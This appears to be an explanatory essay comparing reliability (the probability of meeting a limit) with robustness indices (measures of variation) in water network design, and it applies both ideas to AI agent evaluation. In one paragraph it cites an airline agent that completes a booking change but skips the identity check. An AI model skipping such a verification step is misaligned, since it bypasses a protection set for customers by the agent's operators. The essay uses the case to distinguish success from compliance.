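# Robustness indices and reliability constraints: measuring how performance varies under disturbance

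## Performance, disturbance, reliability and robustness

A reliability constraint requires a system to meet some standard with at least a stated probability, such as adequate water pressure at a tap with probability 0.95. A robustness index is a number that measures how little the system's performance changes when conditions change. Water engineers have worked with both since the 1980s, and since about 2012 some have argued that meeting the constraint does little to improve the index. The same issue now arises in testing AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a database or a web browser), because safety requirements for agents often set a minimum pass rate.

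### Pressure in a water network

A water distribution network carries water from a reservoir or treatment works to customers through pipes, pumps and tanks. Engineers model it as pipes connecting nodes, which are junctions and points where customers draw water. Jung (2013), in *Robust and Resilient Water Distribution Systems*, states that the network's purpose is to deliver the required amount of water at the desired pressure and quality, and attributes low pressure at the tap to changing demand and failing components. Moving water loses energy to friction against the pipe wall, and it loses more when it flows faster or the wall is rough. Pressure at the far end of the network therefore drops when everybody waters the garden on a hot evening, and also as the pipes corrode over decades.

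Whoever sizes the pipes knows neither the future demand nor the future roughness, so the pressure at each node is a random quantity, with a probability distribution instead of a single value. That pressure is the network's *performance*, the measured quantity that matters. A demand surge or a pipe break is a *disturbance*, a change in conditions that the operator does not choose. Customers need a minimum pressure, and this is the *limit*, written c. Its value depends on the use. For fighting urban fires in the United States, Fu, Kapelan and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal design of water distribution systems using many-objective visual analytics*, cite a required pressure of 137.9 kilopascals, or about 14 metres of head. (Head is the height of the column of water that a pressure can hold up.)

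A review of the field, *Robustness and Water Distribution System* (2019), compares two networks whose pressures have the same *mean*, μ, of 28 metres. Pressure ranges from 23 to 33 metres in one and from 18 to 38 in the other. The *variance*, σ², measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation* σ, is in metres. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that every pressure within each range is equally likely, σ is 2.9 metres in the narrow network and 5.8 in the wide one. Dividing σ by the mean gives the *coefficient of variation*, σ/μ, which is 0.10 in the narrow network and 0.21 in the wide one. This coefficient makes different nodes comparable, because a standard deviation of 3 metres matters more at a hilltop tap that averages 15 metres than at a valley tap that averages 60.

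*Reliability* is the probability that performance meets the limit. If the limit is 20 metres, the wide network has a reliability of 0.9, because 18 of the 20 metres in its range lie above the limit, and the narrow network has a reliability of 1. Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982), in *Reliability, Resiliency, Robustness, and Vulnerability Criteria for Water Resource Systems*, define reliability for a system that runs through time as the probability that the system is in a satisfactory state at a given moment. In the long run, this equals the share of time that the system is satisfactory. They mention but do not adopt a stricter definition, the probability that no failure occurs within a fixed period. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a system that is satisfactory on any one day with probability 0.99 has a less than 3 per cent chance of getting through 365 independent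 days without a failure.

The number of nodes a figure covers matters just as much. If each of a hundred nodes meets its limit with probability 0.99, and the nodes fail independently, all hundred meet it with probability 0.37. Real nodes share pipes and tend to lose pressure together, so the true joint probability would usually be higher, though still below 0.99. Designers can't observe this probability before the network is built, so they simulate it. Kapelan, Savic and Walters (2005), in *Multiobjective design of water distribution systems under uncertainty*, gave future water consumption and pipe roughness each a probability distribution. They sampled these by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides a distribution into slices of equal probability and samples from every slice, and calculated the resulting distribution of pressure at the nodes. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy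 of the input distributions.

A reliability figure leaves out *severity*, how much harm a failure does. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a river whose dissolved oxygen is satisfactory 360 days a year. Its reliability is 98.6 per cent whether the other five days stress the fish slightly or kill them.

A *reliability constraint*, more often called a chance constraint in the technical literature, requires reliability to be at least a stated value. The 1989 paper *Water Distribution System Design Under Uncertainties* presents an early model of this type, which minimizes the cost of a network under chance constraints when demand, required pressure and pipe roughness are all uncertain. In the paper's examples, these uncertainties can considerably change the best design and its cost.

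Instead of fixing the required reliability in advance, a designer can compare how much each improvement in reliability costs. Suppose design A costs 10 million and has a reliability of 0.90, design B costs 12 million and has 0.97, and design C costs 13 million and has 0.95. C can be ruled out because B is cheaper and more reliable. The choice between A and B is a trade-off between cost and reliability. These two designs form the *Pareto front*, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Fu and colleagues recommend plotting the front because it lets a decision maker see where returns diminish.

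### The same terms for an AI agent

Most of these terms carry over to an AI agent with little change.

| Term | Water network | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Pressure at a node | Success at a task, or absence of a violation |
| Disturbance | Demand surge, pipe break, rougher pipes | Rerun, reworded instruction, tool fault |
| Limit, c | Minimum pressure | Success, scored 1, or no violation |
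| Mean, μ | Average pressure | Average score over runs |
| Variance, σ² | Spread of pressure around its mean | Spread of scores around their mean |
| Coefficient of variation | σ/μ for pressure | σ/μ for scores, or for costs and running times |
| Reliability | Probability that pressure reaches the minimum | Probability that a run succeeds, or breaks no rule |
| Reliability constraint | Reliability of at least 0.95 at every node | Success probability of at least 0.95, which testers estimate by a pass rate |
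| Pareto front | Best trade-offs between building cost and reliability | Best trade-offs between running cost and reliability |

Performance has to be defined carefully, because an agent can succeed at its task and still break a rule. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking number. This run passes if performance is measured by task success but fails if it is measured by compliance with the rules. An agent therefore has at least two reliabilities, and a requirement has to specify which one it applies to.

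Disturbances include a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a tool timing out or returning a garbled response, and a database delivering the same fields in a different order. A rerun differs from these because the user changes nothing. For a pipe network, the hydraulic equations return the same pressure whenever demand and roughness are the same. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and Rabanser and colleagues note that even with that randomness switched off, variations in server load and in the order of arithmetic operations can alter the output. The operator does not choose these conditions, so a rerun counts as a disturbance in the sense used for water.

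When each attempt scores 1 or 0, the mean score equals the reliability and also determines the variance. An agent that approves a valid refund request on 60 per cent of attempts and denies it on the rest has a mean score and a reliability of 0.6, and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. These quantities are distinct for pressure, where a mean of 28 metres does not show how often the pressure drops below 20.

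### Unstable vocabulary

Kapelan and colleagues used the term "robustness", rather than "reliability", for the probability of meeting the minimum pressure at all nodes simultaneously. According to the 2019 review, this was the first use of "robustness" in the design of water distribution networks. Seven years after Kapelan's paper, Fu and colleagues, including Kapelan, described the same 2005 problem as a trade-off between cost and "system reliability", without changing the definition.

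The term "robustness" was older in water planning more broadly, where it had other meanings. Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982), in *Robustness of water resources systems*, defined it as the likelihood that a project's actual cost stays within some fraction of the lowest cost planners could have achieved had they known the future. Martin Carrasco (1987), in *Identification of Robust Water Resources Planning Strategies*, treated it as a measure of how sensitive a project's performance is to uncertain conditions, which is much closer to the sense used here. He built an index from the variation in net benefits and plotted it against expected net benefits on a Pareto curve.

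*Robustness-based design of water distribution systems* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes robustness from reliability, which it treats as the probability that pressure stays above the limit. It argues that chance constraints might not be the best way to make a network robust, because they concentrate on the likelihood of failure under specified conditions rather than on finding a design that serves customers consistently. It instead proposes an index that limits the variability of pressure. The group's sense of robustness as low variation comes more from what it calculates than from its written definitions. This paper defines robustness in general as the ability to maintain function under a defined set of disturbances, which a high probability of adequate pressure would also satisfy. *Comparison of the robustness-based optimal designs of water distribution systems*, by Jung,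 Kang and other colleagues, defines it as staying "within satisfactory bounds", which again refers to limits rather than variability.

Others use "robustness" without reference to either quantity. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) classifies a family of planning methods that first identify the scenarios in which a plan performs badly and only then, if at all, assess how likely those scenarios are. The 2019 review also covers "structural robustness", which concerns how well connected the pipes are, and criticizes many studies for using "robustness" to mean reliability.

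In AI research, the meaning of "reliability" has widened to include robustness, which Jung and colleagues compared with reliability in 2014. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) divides an agent's reliability into three dimensions: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to rewording, and tolerance of infrastructure faults. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which examines an agent with access to files, tools and messages, uses the term to mean completing tasks "consistently, robustly, and safely" as runs and conditions vary. Rabanser and colleagues, who measured such properties on 15 models, divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The term "robustness" has stayed closer to its older use. *AgentPerturb* (2026), for example, contrasts an agent's robustness under realistic noise in its instructions and tool feedback with its competence under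 clean test conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues knowingly depart from the classical engineering definition of reliability, which is how likely a system is to keep doing its job, with no failures, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. They argue that no part of this definition is well defined for an agent, because an outcome may look acceptable even though the agent reached it unsafely, the range of possible tasks is open-ended, and conditions shift as software and users change. They offer their measures as a working substitute until the field can formalise these concepts.

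This is a fair description of the difficulty, but it doesn't rule out the narrow sense. Anyone who reports a pass rate has chosen a set of tasks, a way of grading and a set of conditions, and the probability is well defined relative to those choices. It may not hold for the tasks that customers actually bring, and water engineers face the same problem. Jung and colleagues object to reliability-based design partly because it requires a demand condition and a probability distribution that are not straightforward to specify in practice. The narrow sense is also easier to check a number against than an umbrella term for four properties.

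From here on, reliability means only the probability that performance meets the limit. Robustness means that performance changes little under disturbance, and a robustness index is any formula for scoring this. Broader uses of either word by cited authors are noted where they occur.

### The question for whoever writes the requirement

For an engineer specifying a network, or a company deciding whether an agent is fit to handle refunds without supervision, the easiest requirement to write is a probability. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that agents meet minimum thresholds on consistency and safety before moving from a pilot into production. The person who writes or judges such a requirement needs to know whether a required probability also limits variation, or whether variation needs its own requirement.

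Variation can matter even when there is no risk of breaching the limit. Leakage from pipes grows with pressure, and in the model that Fu and colleagues use it grows slightly faster than in proportion, so a node leaks over 40 per cent more when its pressure swings up to 38 metres than it does at 28. A minimum pressure requirement does not prevent this extra leakage. When the refund agent's answers vary, customers with the same claim are treated unequally.

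Hashimoto and colleagues showed in 1982 that mean and variance together do not determine reliability. They drew two histories of performance that are mirror images of each other about the same mean, so their variances are also equal. One history drops below the required standard twice, while the other never does.

Water engineers disagree about the opposite direction, whether raising reliability reduces variation. Jung, Kang and Lansey (2012), in *Water distribution network design using a robustness index*, state that raising reliability mainly raises the mean pressure at the worst-served nodes and does not improve robustness in the sense of reducing pressure variation. Jung's dissertation, from the following year, accepts that improving reliability will improve robustness but leaves open how.

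## Does a reliability figure show how much performance varies?

Jung and colleagues argued in 2012 that designing networks for reliability raised mean pressure without making it steadier. Engineers had first looked for the cheapest network that still delivered the required pressure at the critical node, where pressure is lowest. Over the next two decades, they began to account for uncertainty by looking for networks that combined a low cost with a high probability of adequate pressure as demand and pipe roughness varied. In the dissertation, Jung calls variation an aspect of performance that reliability "does not encompass".

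This objection contains two claims. The first is that a reader cannot tell from a reliability figure how much pressure varies, which arithmetic can settle. The second is that raising reliability does not change how much pressure varies. Whether that is true depends on how the designer raises reliability.

### Equal reliability, unequal variation

The narrow and wide networks from *Robustness and Water Distribution System* have pressures of 23 to 33 metres and 18 to 38 metres. If the limit is 15 metres, neither network ever falls below it, so both have a reliability of 1, although the wide network's standard deviation is twice the narrow one's. Moving the limit changes how their reliabilities compare, even though the spread of pressure in each network stays the same. If every pressure in each range is equally likely, as before, the narrow network is more reliable at a limit of 20 metres. At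 28 metres, the mean of both, each has a reliability of 0.5. At 30 metres the wide network is more reliable, by 0.4 to 0.3, because its pressures rise further above the mean.

Real pressures cluster around their mean, and engineers often approximate them by a normal distribution, the bell curve. Write Y for performance and Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below z. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ turns Y into such a variable, so

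R = P(Y ≥ c) = P((Y − μ)/σ ≥ (c − μ)/σ) = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ) = Φ((μ − c)/σ).

The last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. Reliability therefore depends only on (μ − c)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the limit. This is the *safety margin ratio*, which structural engineers call the reliability index.

Here are three designs with invented numbers and a limit of 20 metres.

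| Design | Mean μ (m) | Standard deviation σ (m) | Coefficient of variation | Safety margin ratio | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 0.9993 |
| B | 36 | 5 | 0.14 | 3.2 | 0.9993 |
| C | 24 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 2.67 | 0.9962 |

A and B have the same reliability, though pressure varies twice as much in B as in A. Pressure varies least in C, but C is the least reliable, so a reliability requirement of 0.999 would accept B and reject C.

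The requirement R ≥ p can be rewritten as μ − zσ ≥ c, where z is the number for which Φ(z) = p. For p = 0.999, z is 3.09. A designer may therefore add a metre of standard deviation as long as the mean rises by 3.09 metres. On the first claim, then, Jung and colleagues are right: reliability fixes a ratio and leaves σ open. Someone who knows the mean and the limit as well can work back to σ, provided that the distribution really is normal. (An outcome scored only as pass or fail is an exception, because its mean already fixes its variance.)

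### Raising the mean or reducing the spread

Suppose the owner of design C wants it to be as reliable as A and B. Raising the supply tank by 0.8 metres adds 0.8 metres of pressure at every node, provided customers draw the same amount of water as before. The mean rises to 24.8 metres and the ratio to 3.2, while σ stays at 1.5. Reliability improves without any change in how much pressure varies, as the 2012 objection implies.

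Widening pipes, by contrast, can both raise reliability and reduce variation. Suppose one pipe feeds a node from a source 40 metres higher, and friction takes away 16 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Pressure at the node then averages 24 metres, also with a standard deviation of 2, and its reliability is 0.977. For a given flow, friction loss falls roughly with the fifth power of the pipe's diameter, so a pipe about 15 per cent wider halves every loss. Mean pressure rises to 32 metres, which raises reliability, and the standard deviation drops to 1.

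In a network with loops, the flow redistributes when one pipe changes, so the result will be less tidy. Still, the example shows that the second claim can't be true of every design. It may also explain why Jung, who accepted in 2013 that improving reliability improves robustness, still wanted a separate measure of variation. Researchers who compared the two quantities across 16 real networks found only a weak correlation, as one would expect if networks differ both in how high their pressure is and in how steady it is.

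### When less variation means more reliability

The objection fails outright when the designer cannot raise the mean. With μ fixed at 28 metres and c at 20 metres, reliability is 0.945 when σ is 5 metres, 0.9993 when it is 2.5 metres, and 0.99997 when it is 2 metres. Reliability also rises as σ falls for other distributions, provided the mean lies above the limit and the distribution keeps its shape. Reducing σ moves all outcomes towards the mean, which takes some from below the limit to above it and none from above to below.

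When the mean is capped, a reliability constraint limits variation to σ ≤ (μ − c)/z. For example, if old pipes can't withstand an average above 28 metres, a required reliability of 0.999 means σ must be at most 2.6 metres. A required probability therefore limits variation only if something else in the specification stops the mean from rising.

When the mean is below the limit, the effect reverses, and a larger σ raises reliability. A hilltop node that averages 18 metres against the limit of 20 reaches the limit 2 per cent of the time if σ is 1 metre, and 31 per cent of the time if σ is 4 metres. An engineer who maximizes reliability at this node but cannot raise its mean will make its pressure less steady. If the mean equals the limit, reliability is 0.5 whatever σ is.

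All of these results assume a known shape. Often an engineer has a decent estimate of the mean and variance and little idea of the rest of the distribution, especially of its lower end, where data are scarce. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, covers this case. For any distribution with a mean above the limit,

P(Y < c) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (μ − c)²).

The bound is 6.25/(6.25 + 64), or 0.089, for design A and 25/(25 + 256), also 0.089, for design B. Dividing the numerator and denominator by σ² gives 1/(1 + k²), where k is the safety margin ratio, so designs with equal ratios have equal bounds. For design C, the bound is 0.123.

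These bounds are far weaker than the normal figures. If pressure is normally distributed, A and B each fail with probability 0.0007, and the bound is about 130 times larger. But it cannot be tightened without further information. Suppose a node sits just below 20 metres for 8.9 per cent of the time, perhaps when a pump trips, and at 28.8 metres otherwise. It has almost exactly the mean and standard deviation of design A, and it fails as often as the bound allows. Guaranteeing a reliability of 0.95 for every possible distribution requires a margin ratio of 4.4, compared with 1.6 under the normal assumption. For 0.999 the ratios are 31.6 and 3.1.

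So a limit on variance, together with a known mean, guarantees some reliability. But a reliability figure doesn't limit variance, because pressure that never drops below the required minimum can still vary by any amount above it.

### How often a system fails and how badly

Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, criticize reliability for a different reason, which is that it ignores the size of a failure. The usual definition counts a structure as either failed or not, so a load that exceeds its strength by 0.01 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 100. A designer would much prefer the smaller excess, particularly since the failure threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

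They illustrate this with a load of 100 units and two designs whose strengths both average 150. One design's strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. The other's has a triangular distribution between 98.4 and 175.8, with its peak at 175.8. Both designs fail with probability 0.000429. The triangular design can never fall more than 1.6 units short of the load, but the normal design has a 0.000263 probability of falling more than 2 units short, which is over half of its total probability of failure.

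This example is also relevant to the water engineers' remedy. The triangular design has a standard deviation of 18.2, which is larger than the normal design's, but when it fails, it falls short by about 0.5 units on average, compared with 3.9 for the normal design. The two designs have equal means and reliabilities, so a rule that favoured low variance would choose the normal design, even though its failures are more severe. This happens because variance counts deviations on both sides of the mean, while severity depends on the lower end of the distribution.

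Crespo, Kenny and Giesy found something similar in *Robust Design Optimization via Failure Domain Bounding*. They optimized the same system by three criteria, using a performance measure whose ideal value is 0 and whose larger values are worse. The first design minimized the average squared distance from 0, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. The second minimized the worst possible value. The third used a reliability criterion, minimizing the probability of a value in the upper part of the range. The worst possible values of the three designs were 105.6, 57.9 and 58.8, respectively. They explain that likely outcomes drive the squared-distance criterion, while extreme ones drive the reliability criterion. They still consider the squared-distance criterion attractive in practice, especially when unfavourable performance is improbable. The example is small and constructed, but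 it shows that a design can stay close to its target most of the time and still have a worse worst case than the alternatives.

The simplest measure of severity is the average shortfall among failures. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, call this the Expected Failure Deficit and build a new reliability index on it, using the normal distribution as the benchmark. Designs A and B fail equally often, but if pressure is normally distributed, the average shortfall is 0.67 metres for A and 1.35 metres for B. Design C's average shortfall is only 0.46 metres, but it fails more than five times as often as A or B, so the average shortfall needs to be reported with the reliability figure.

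*Conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, combines the two. It is the average of a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. Rockafellar and Royset call it the superquantile and define it for quantities where high values are bad. For pressure, where low values are bad, the measure is the average of the lowest outcomes, which *Welfare at Risk* (2025) uses for losses in welfare. For a normal distribution, this average lies a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean, 2.67 for the worst 1 per cent and 3.37 for the worst 0.1 per cent.

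| Design | Average shortfall when it fails (m) | Average of the worst 1% (m) | Average of the worst 0.1% (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| B | 1.35 | 22.7 | 19.2 |
| C | 0.46 | 20.0 | 18.9 |

B is better than A at 1 per cent because its mean is higher, but worse at 0.1 per cent, where its larger spread outweighs that advantage. Anyone writing a requirement in this form has to decide how far into the tail to look.

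The *buffered failure probability*, which Rockafellar and Royset introduced in 2010, reverses the calculation to give a probability again. It is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average equals the limit. It is never smaller than the ordinary failure probability, because it has to include some acceptable outcomes to balance the failures. A designer can replace the failure probability with it in a reliability constraint, and any design that meets the new requirement also meets the old one.

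In the example with the load of 100, the buffered failure probability is 0.00113 for the normal design and 0.000965 for the triangular one. The ranking now matches the designer's preference, but the gap is small for two designs whose average shortfalls differ by a factor of seven. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, compare two systems with an equal failure probability of 0.000245, one of which faces a load with a heavier tail. Their buffered probabilities differ by about 5 per cent.

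The buffered probability does not separate equally reliable designs when performance is normally distributed. Broccardo and Royset show that if performance is a linear function of normal variables, the buffered probability depends only on the safety margin ratio. A and B therefore tie again, at 0.0018, even though they fall short by different amounts. For someone who cares how deep a failure is in metres, the average shortfall or the conditional value-at-risk is a better measure.

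Reducing severity can also lower reliability. In *Risk Measures in Engineering Design under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar and Royset start with a truss, a frame of seven bars with the same cross-section, and redistribute the material to minimize the average overload, counting cases without an overload as zero. The average overload falls by about 3 per cent, but the probability of failure rises from 0.00044 to 0.00053. These figures come from 100,000 simulated cases, in which failures rise from 44 to 53.

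### Does variation above the limit matter?

The argument for using reliability is that the limit marks the point where harm begins. A household with enough pressure for its shower gains nothing from exactly the same pressure at every hour. If having enough pressure is all that matters, A and B differ only in how deep their rare failures are, and the rest of B's extra variation does its customers no harm.

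A measure of variation can even favour a network that is never better and sometimes worse. Suppose one node always has 21 metres of pressure, and another has 21 metres half of the time and 41 metres the other half. The second node never has less pressure than the first, yet its coefficient of variation is 0.32 and the first node's is 0. Rockafellar and Royset raise this objection to a common rule for costs, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The rule can rate one option as riskier than another that costs more in every possible case.

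Reliability is also easier to interpret. The 2019 review favours measuring variation, but concedes that a value of 0.8 on its preferred index gives little indication of how well a network supplies its customers, whereas a reliability of 0.8 means that pressure is adequate 80 per cent of the time.

I find this defence convincing only if the limit is in the right place and is the only limit.

Leakage does harm even when pressure is above the minimum. But in Fu and colleagues' model, leakage is nearly proportional to pressure, so the extra water lost when pressure is high nearly cancels out the water saved when it is low. Average leakage therefore depends almost entirely on mean pressure. B leaks about a third more than A because its pressure averages 36 metres instead of 28, and it would do so even if its pressure were constant.

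If pressure above some level does harm, for instance by bursting old pipes, the requirement can include an upper limit. Crespo and colleagues define their reliability criterion this way, as the probability of staying within an admissible range. With a range of 20 to 36 metres, A's reliability is 0.9986 and C's is still 0.9962, but B's drops to 0.50 because half of its pressures are now too high. The upper limit prevents B from offsetting its wide spread with a high mean, which is how it reached its earlier reliability.

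## Choosing a robustness index

A specification that limits variation separately from reliability needs a formula for variation. Engineers have proposed many, and different formulas can rank the same designs in opposite orders. The three invented designs from the previous section illustrate this. Design A has a mean of 28 metres and a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, B has 36 and 5, and C has 24 and 1.5, all with a limit of 20 metres.

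### Spread compared with the distance to the limit

*Deterministic vs. Stochastic Design of Water Distribution Networks* (Giustolisi, Laucelli and Colombo, 2009) introduced the first index for water networks to include pressure variation explicitly, according to *Robustness and Water Distribution System*. The index at each node is the mean pressure head minus the minimum pressure head, divided by the standard deviation. The network's index is the lowest value among its nodes.

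The review's phrase "minimum pressure head" probably means the minimum that customers require, rather than the lowest pressure that occurs. An index based on the lowest pressure would be poor because it would give the same score to the review's networks with 23 to 33 metres and 18 to 38 metres. When all pressures in a range are equally likely, the mean is 1.73 standard deviations above the lowest value, however wide the range is. The required minimum also fits the 2009 paper's description of its objective as "hydraulic reliability", although *Deterministic design as starting point for Stochastic multi-objective design* (Laucelli, Colombo and colleagues, 2007), an earlier account of a similar procedure, refers to maximizing "network robustness".

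On this reading, the index is the safety margin ratio, (μ − c)/σ, so it ranks normally distributed designs in the same order as reliability does. A and B tie at 3.2 despite their different spreads, and C scores 2.67. Setting a minimum for the index is then equivalent to setting a minimum reliability, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants to account for variation that reliability ignores.

The ratio has practical advantages over a simulated probability. A simulation of 1,000 cases will usually contain no failures whether a design's reliability is 0.9999 or 0.99999, but the same cases give a usable estimate of each design's mean and standard deviation. The ratio can also save computing time. Search methods such as genetic algorithms evaluate thousands of candidate networks, and a full probability calculation for each can take too long. *Least-Cost Design of Water Distribution Networks under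 Demand Uncertainty* (Babayan, Kapelan and colleagues, 2005) avoids this by turning the probabilistic problem into a deterministic one that uses the standard deviation.

The equivalence with reliability fails when pressure is not normally distributed. Giustolisi and colleagues modelled uncertain demand and roughness with a family of distributions based on the beta function. These need not be bell-shaped, so the resulting pressure distributions need not be bell-shaped either. Assuming a normal distribution can underestimate reliability. The node from the previous section that alternates between 21 and 41 metres has a ratio of 1.1, which would mean a reliability of 0.86 under a normal distribution, but its pressure never falls below 20 metres.

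An example from steelmaking shows the opposite error. In *A Comparative Analysis of Robust and Reliable Designs*, Ghasemzadeh, Digonta and colleagues (2025) studied the *error margin index*, which they credit to Choi and colleagues. It divides the difference between the mean output and a target by the variation in the output. When the target is a lower limit, this is again the safety margin ratio, except that the denominator adds two standard deviations, one from uncertain inputs and one from errors in the simulation model. The standard deviations of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding them can overstate the spread by up to 41 per cent, which makes the index more cautious.

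The test case was a simulated process that rolls hot steel into rods, and the performance was yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently. The temperature varied at random. Some runs also mixed three published models that predict different strengths for the same steel, which produced a lopsided distribution of strengths. One design met the requirement that the index exceed 1, but its reliability was 0.66 against a target of 0.9. Part of the gap arises because an index of 1 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.84 even for a normal output. The further drop from 0.84 to 0.66 is due to the shape of the distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, reliability at an index of 1 could be as low as 0.5.

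Ghasemzadeh and colleagues keep the index as the design goal and add a reliability constraint. The designer chooses a target value for the index, and the required reliability is Φ of that value. The constraint adds nothing to the target index if the output is normally distributed, but otherwise it can rule out designs that meet the target. Checking the constraint takes more computation than calculating the index, because a designer can approximate a mean and variance from a few runs of the model, while estimating a probability takes many hundreds, especially at 0.99 or above. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues caution against generalizing their results beyond this process without further study.

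### Spread compared with the mean

Jung and colleagues' 2014 index omits the limit. They calculated one minus the coefficient of variation, 1 − σ/μ, at each node and again used the lowest value as the network's score. A scores 0.911, B 0.861 and C 0.938, so C ranks first although it is the least reliable of the three designs.

Jung's and Giustolisi's indices are closely related. The ratio μ/σ, the inverse of the coefficient of variation, is the safety margin ratio for a limit of zero. Jung's index therefore ranks designs by how many standard deviations their mean lies above zero pressure, and Giustolisi's by how many it lies above the required pressure. Lowering the limit gives more weight to the spread. C ranks above A once the limit is below 18 metres, and for a limit far below zero the ranking would depend almost entirely on σ.

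A higher mean still raises the score on Jung's 2014 index. Raising C's supply tank by 6 metres would lift its score from 0.938 to 0.95 without making its pressure any steadier. The 2019 review presents this as an advantage, because a higher score means both less variation and higher average pressure at the critical node. But in 2012 Jung and colleagues had complained that the main result of raising reliability was higher mean pressure at the critical nodes. The 2014 index does weaken the incentive to raise mean pressure. At design A, an extra metre of mean pressure offsets 0.31 metres of standard deviation under the safety margin ratio, but only 0.09 metres under the 2014 index.

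Across 16 real networks, Jung's group found a correlation of −0.06 between the lowest nodal robustness and the lowest nodal reliability. This sample is too small to prove that the two measures are different quantities, although the review treats it as proof. Under the usual assumptions, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.45. The formulas are better evidence, because they use different reference points.

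A coefficient of variation also depends on where the scale starts. Water engineers measure pressure relative to atmospheric pressure, so absolute pressure is about 10 metres of head higher. On the usual scale, design A scores 0.911 and a hilltop node with a mean of 15 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres scores 0.900. On the absolute scale, A scores 0.934 and the hilltop node 0.940, so the order reverses although no customer's supply has changed. The standard deviation is the same on both scales, and so is the safety margin ratio if the engineer shifts the limit along with the mean.

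Dividing by the mean makes most sense when the spread grows in proportion to the mean, as it does for an instrument whose error is a fixed percentage of its reading. Pressure, however, tends to become both lower and less steady when friction losses are larger, as the example of the widened pipe showed.

The same difficulty affects an older measure from manufacturing. Genichi Taguchi, the engineer who introduced the term "robust design", scored products by a *signal-to-noise ratio*. When the product should hit a target value, the standard formula is 10 log₁₀(μ²/σ²), in decibels. This equals −20 log₁₀(σ/μ), so it ranks designs exactly as Jung's index, 1 − σ/μ, does. Statisticians have criticized the ratio for confounding the mean with the variance, and the criticism applies equally to Jung's index. A design with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2.5 scores 21.0 decibels, and so does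 one with a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 5. If the score rises, an engineer can't tell from it whether the mean went up or the spread went down.

Taguchi used a different formula for quantities that should be as large as possible: −10 log₁₀ of the average of 1/y², where y is each measured value. This score depends mostly on the mean. For design A, the spread changes it by only about 0.1 decibels.

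| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (μ − c)/σ, with c at 20 m | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.67 | A and B |
| 1 − σ/μ | 0.911 | 0.861 | 0.938 | C |
| Taguchi's ratio for a target value (dB) | 21.0 | 17.1 | 24.1 | C |
| Taguchi's ratio when larger is better (dB, approximate) | 28.8 | 30.9 | 27.6 | B |
| Standard deviation (m) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | C |

Taguchi's two ratios rank the designs in opposite orders, so readers learn very little from a "signal-to-noise ratio" reported without its formula.

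### Daily swings and failure counts

*Robustness-based optimal pump design and scheduling for water distribution systems* (2016) subtracts each node's lowest pressure of the day from its highest and uses the largest difference in the network as its index. Lower values are better, and raising a tank does not improve the index. It is in metres, so an operator can interpret it directly, and calculating it requires a daily pattern of demand but no probability distribution. The index suits pumps, which change pressure as they switch on and off. When the study capped the index, its design model chose a larger number of small pumps.

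A node whose pressure stays at 5 metres all day gets a perfect score on this index, so a designer has to pair the index with a minimum pressure. The index also depends only on the day's highest and lowest pressures, so one brief dip counts as much as hourly swings of the same size. The range tends to widen with the number of readings. On average, 24 independent readings from a normal distribution span 3.9 standard deviations, while 100 readings span 5.0. Pressures at successive times are not independent, so these figures won't hold exactly in a network, but two swings are still comparable only if both come from readings taken at the same interval.

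The 2019 review describes an index by Puccini and colleagues, who looked at pipe breaks instead of daily demand. They break one pipe at a time in the model and count the nodes whose pressure drops below the allowable minimum. They then average the share of deficient nodes over all the pipes and subtract that average from 1. If each break in a 20-node network leaves one node short of pressure, the index is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

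Despite its name, this index is a form of reliability, the probability that a randomly chosen node still has adequate pressure after a randomly chosen pipe breaks. Like any reliability figure, it leaves out severity and variation, as the review points out. The score is 0.95 whether the deficient node is half a metre short or dry. The formula also weights all pipes equally, although old pipes break more often than new ones, and all nodes equally, although one may serve a hospital and another a car park.

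Adding up the pressure shortfalls in metres corrects the first of these faults. Unlike the standard deviation, this sum doesn't penalize a node for sometimes having more pressure than it needs. *Lost in Optimisation of Water Distribution Systems*, a review of the design literature, lists one model that minimizes the total head deficit over all nodes and another that sums the pressure violations over future scenarios, time intervals, demand conditions and nodes. It also lists a model that maximizes the smallest pressure surplus over the whole construction period, under the name "network reliability".

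Other indices measure the layout of the pipes and leave out pressure. One example is the average node degree, the average number of pipes that meet at a node. A high value means that water has many possible detours, but a detour through a very narrow pipe carries little water. The 2019 review reports that optimizing for such measures added pipes of the smallest available diameter, 50 millimetres, which served no hydraulic purpose and only increased the count.

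### Sensitivity to small changes

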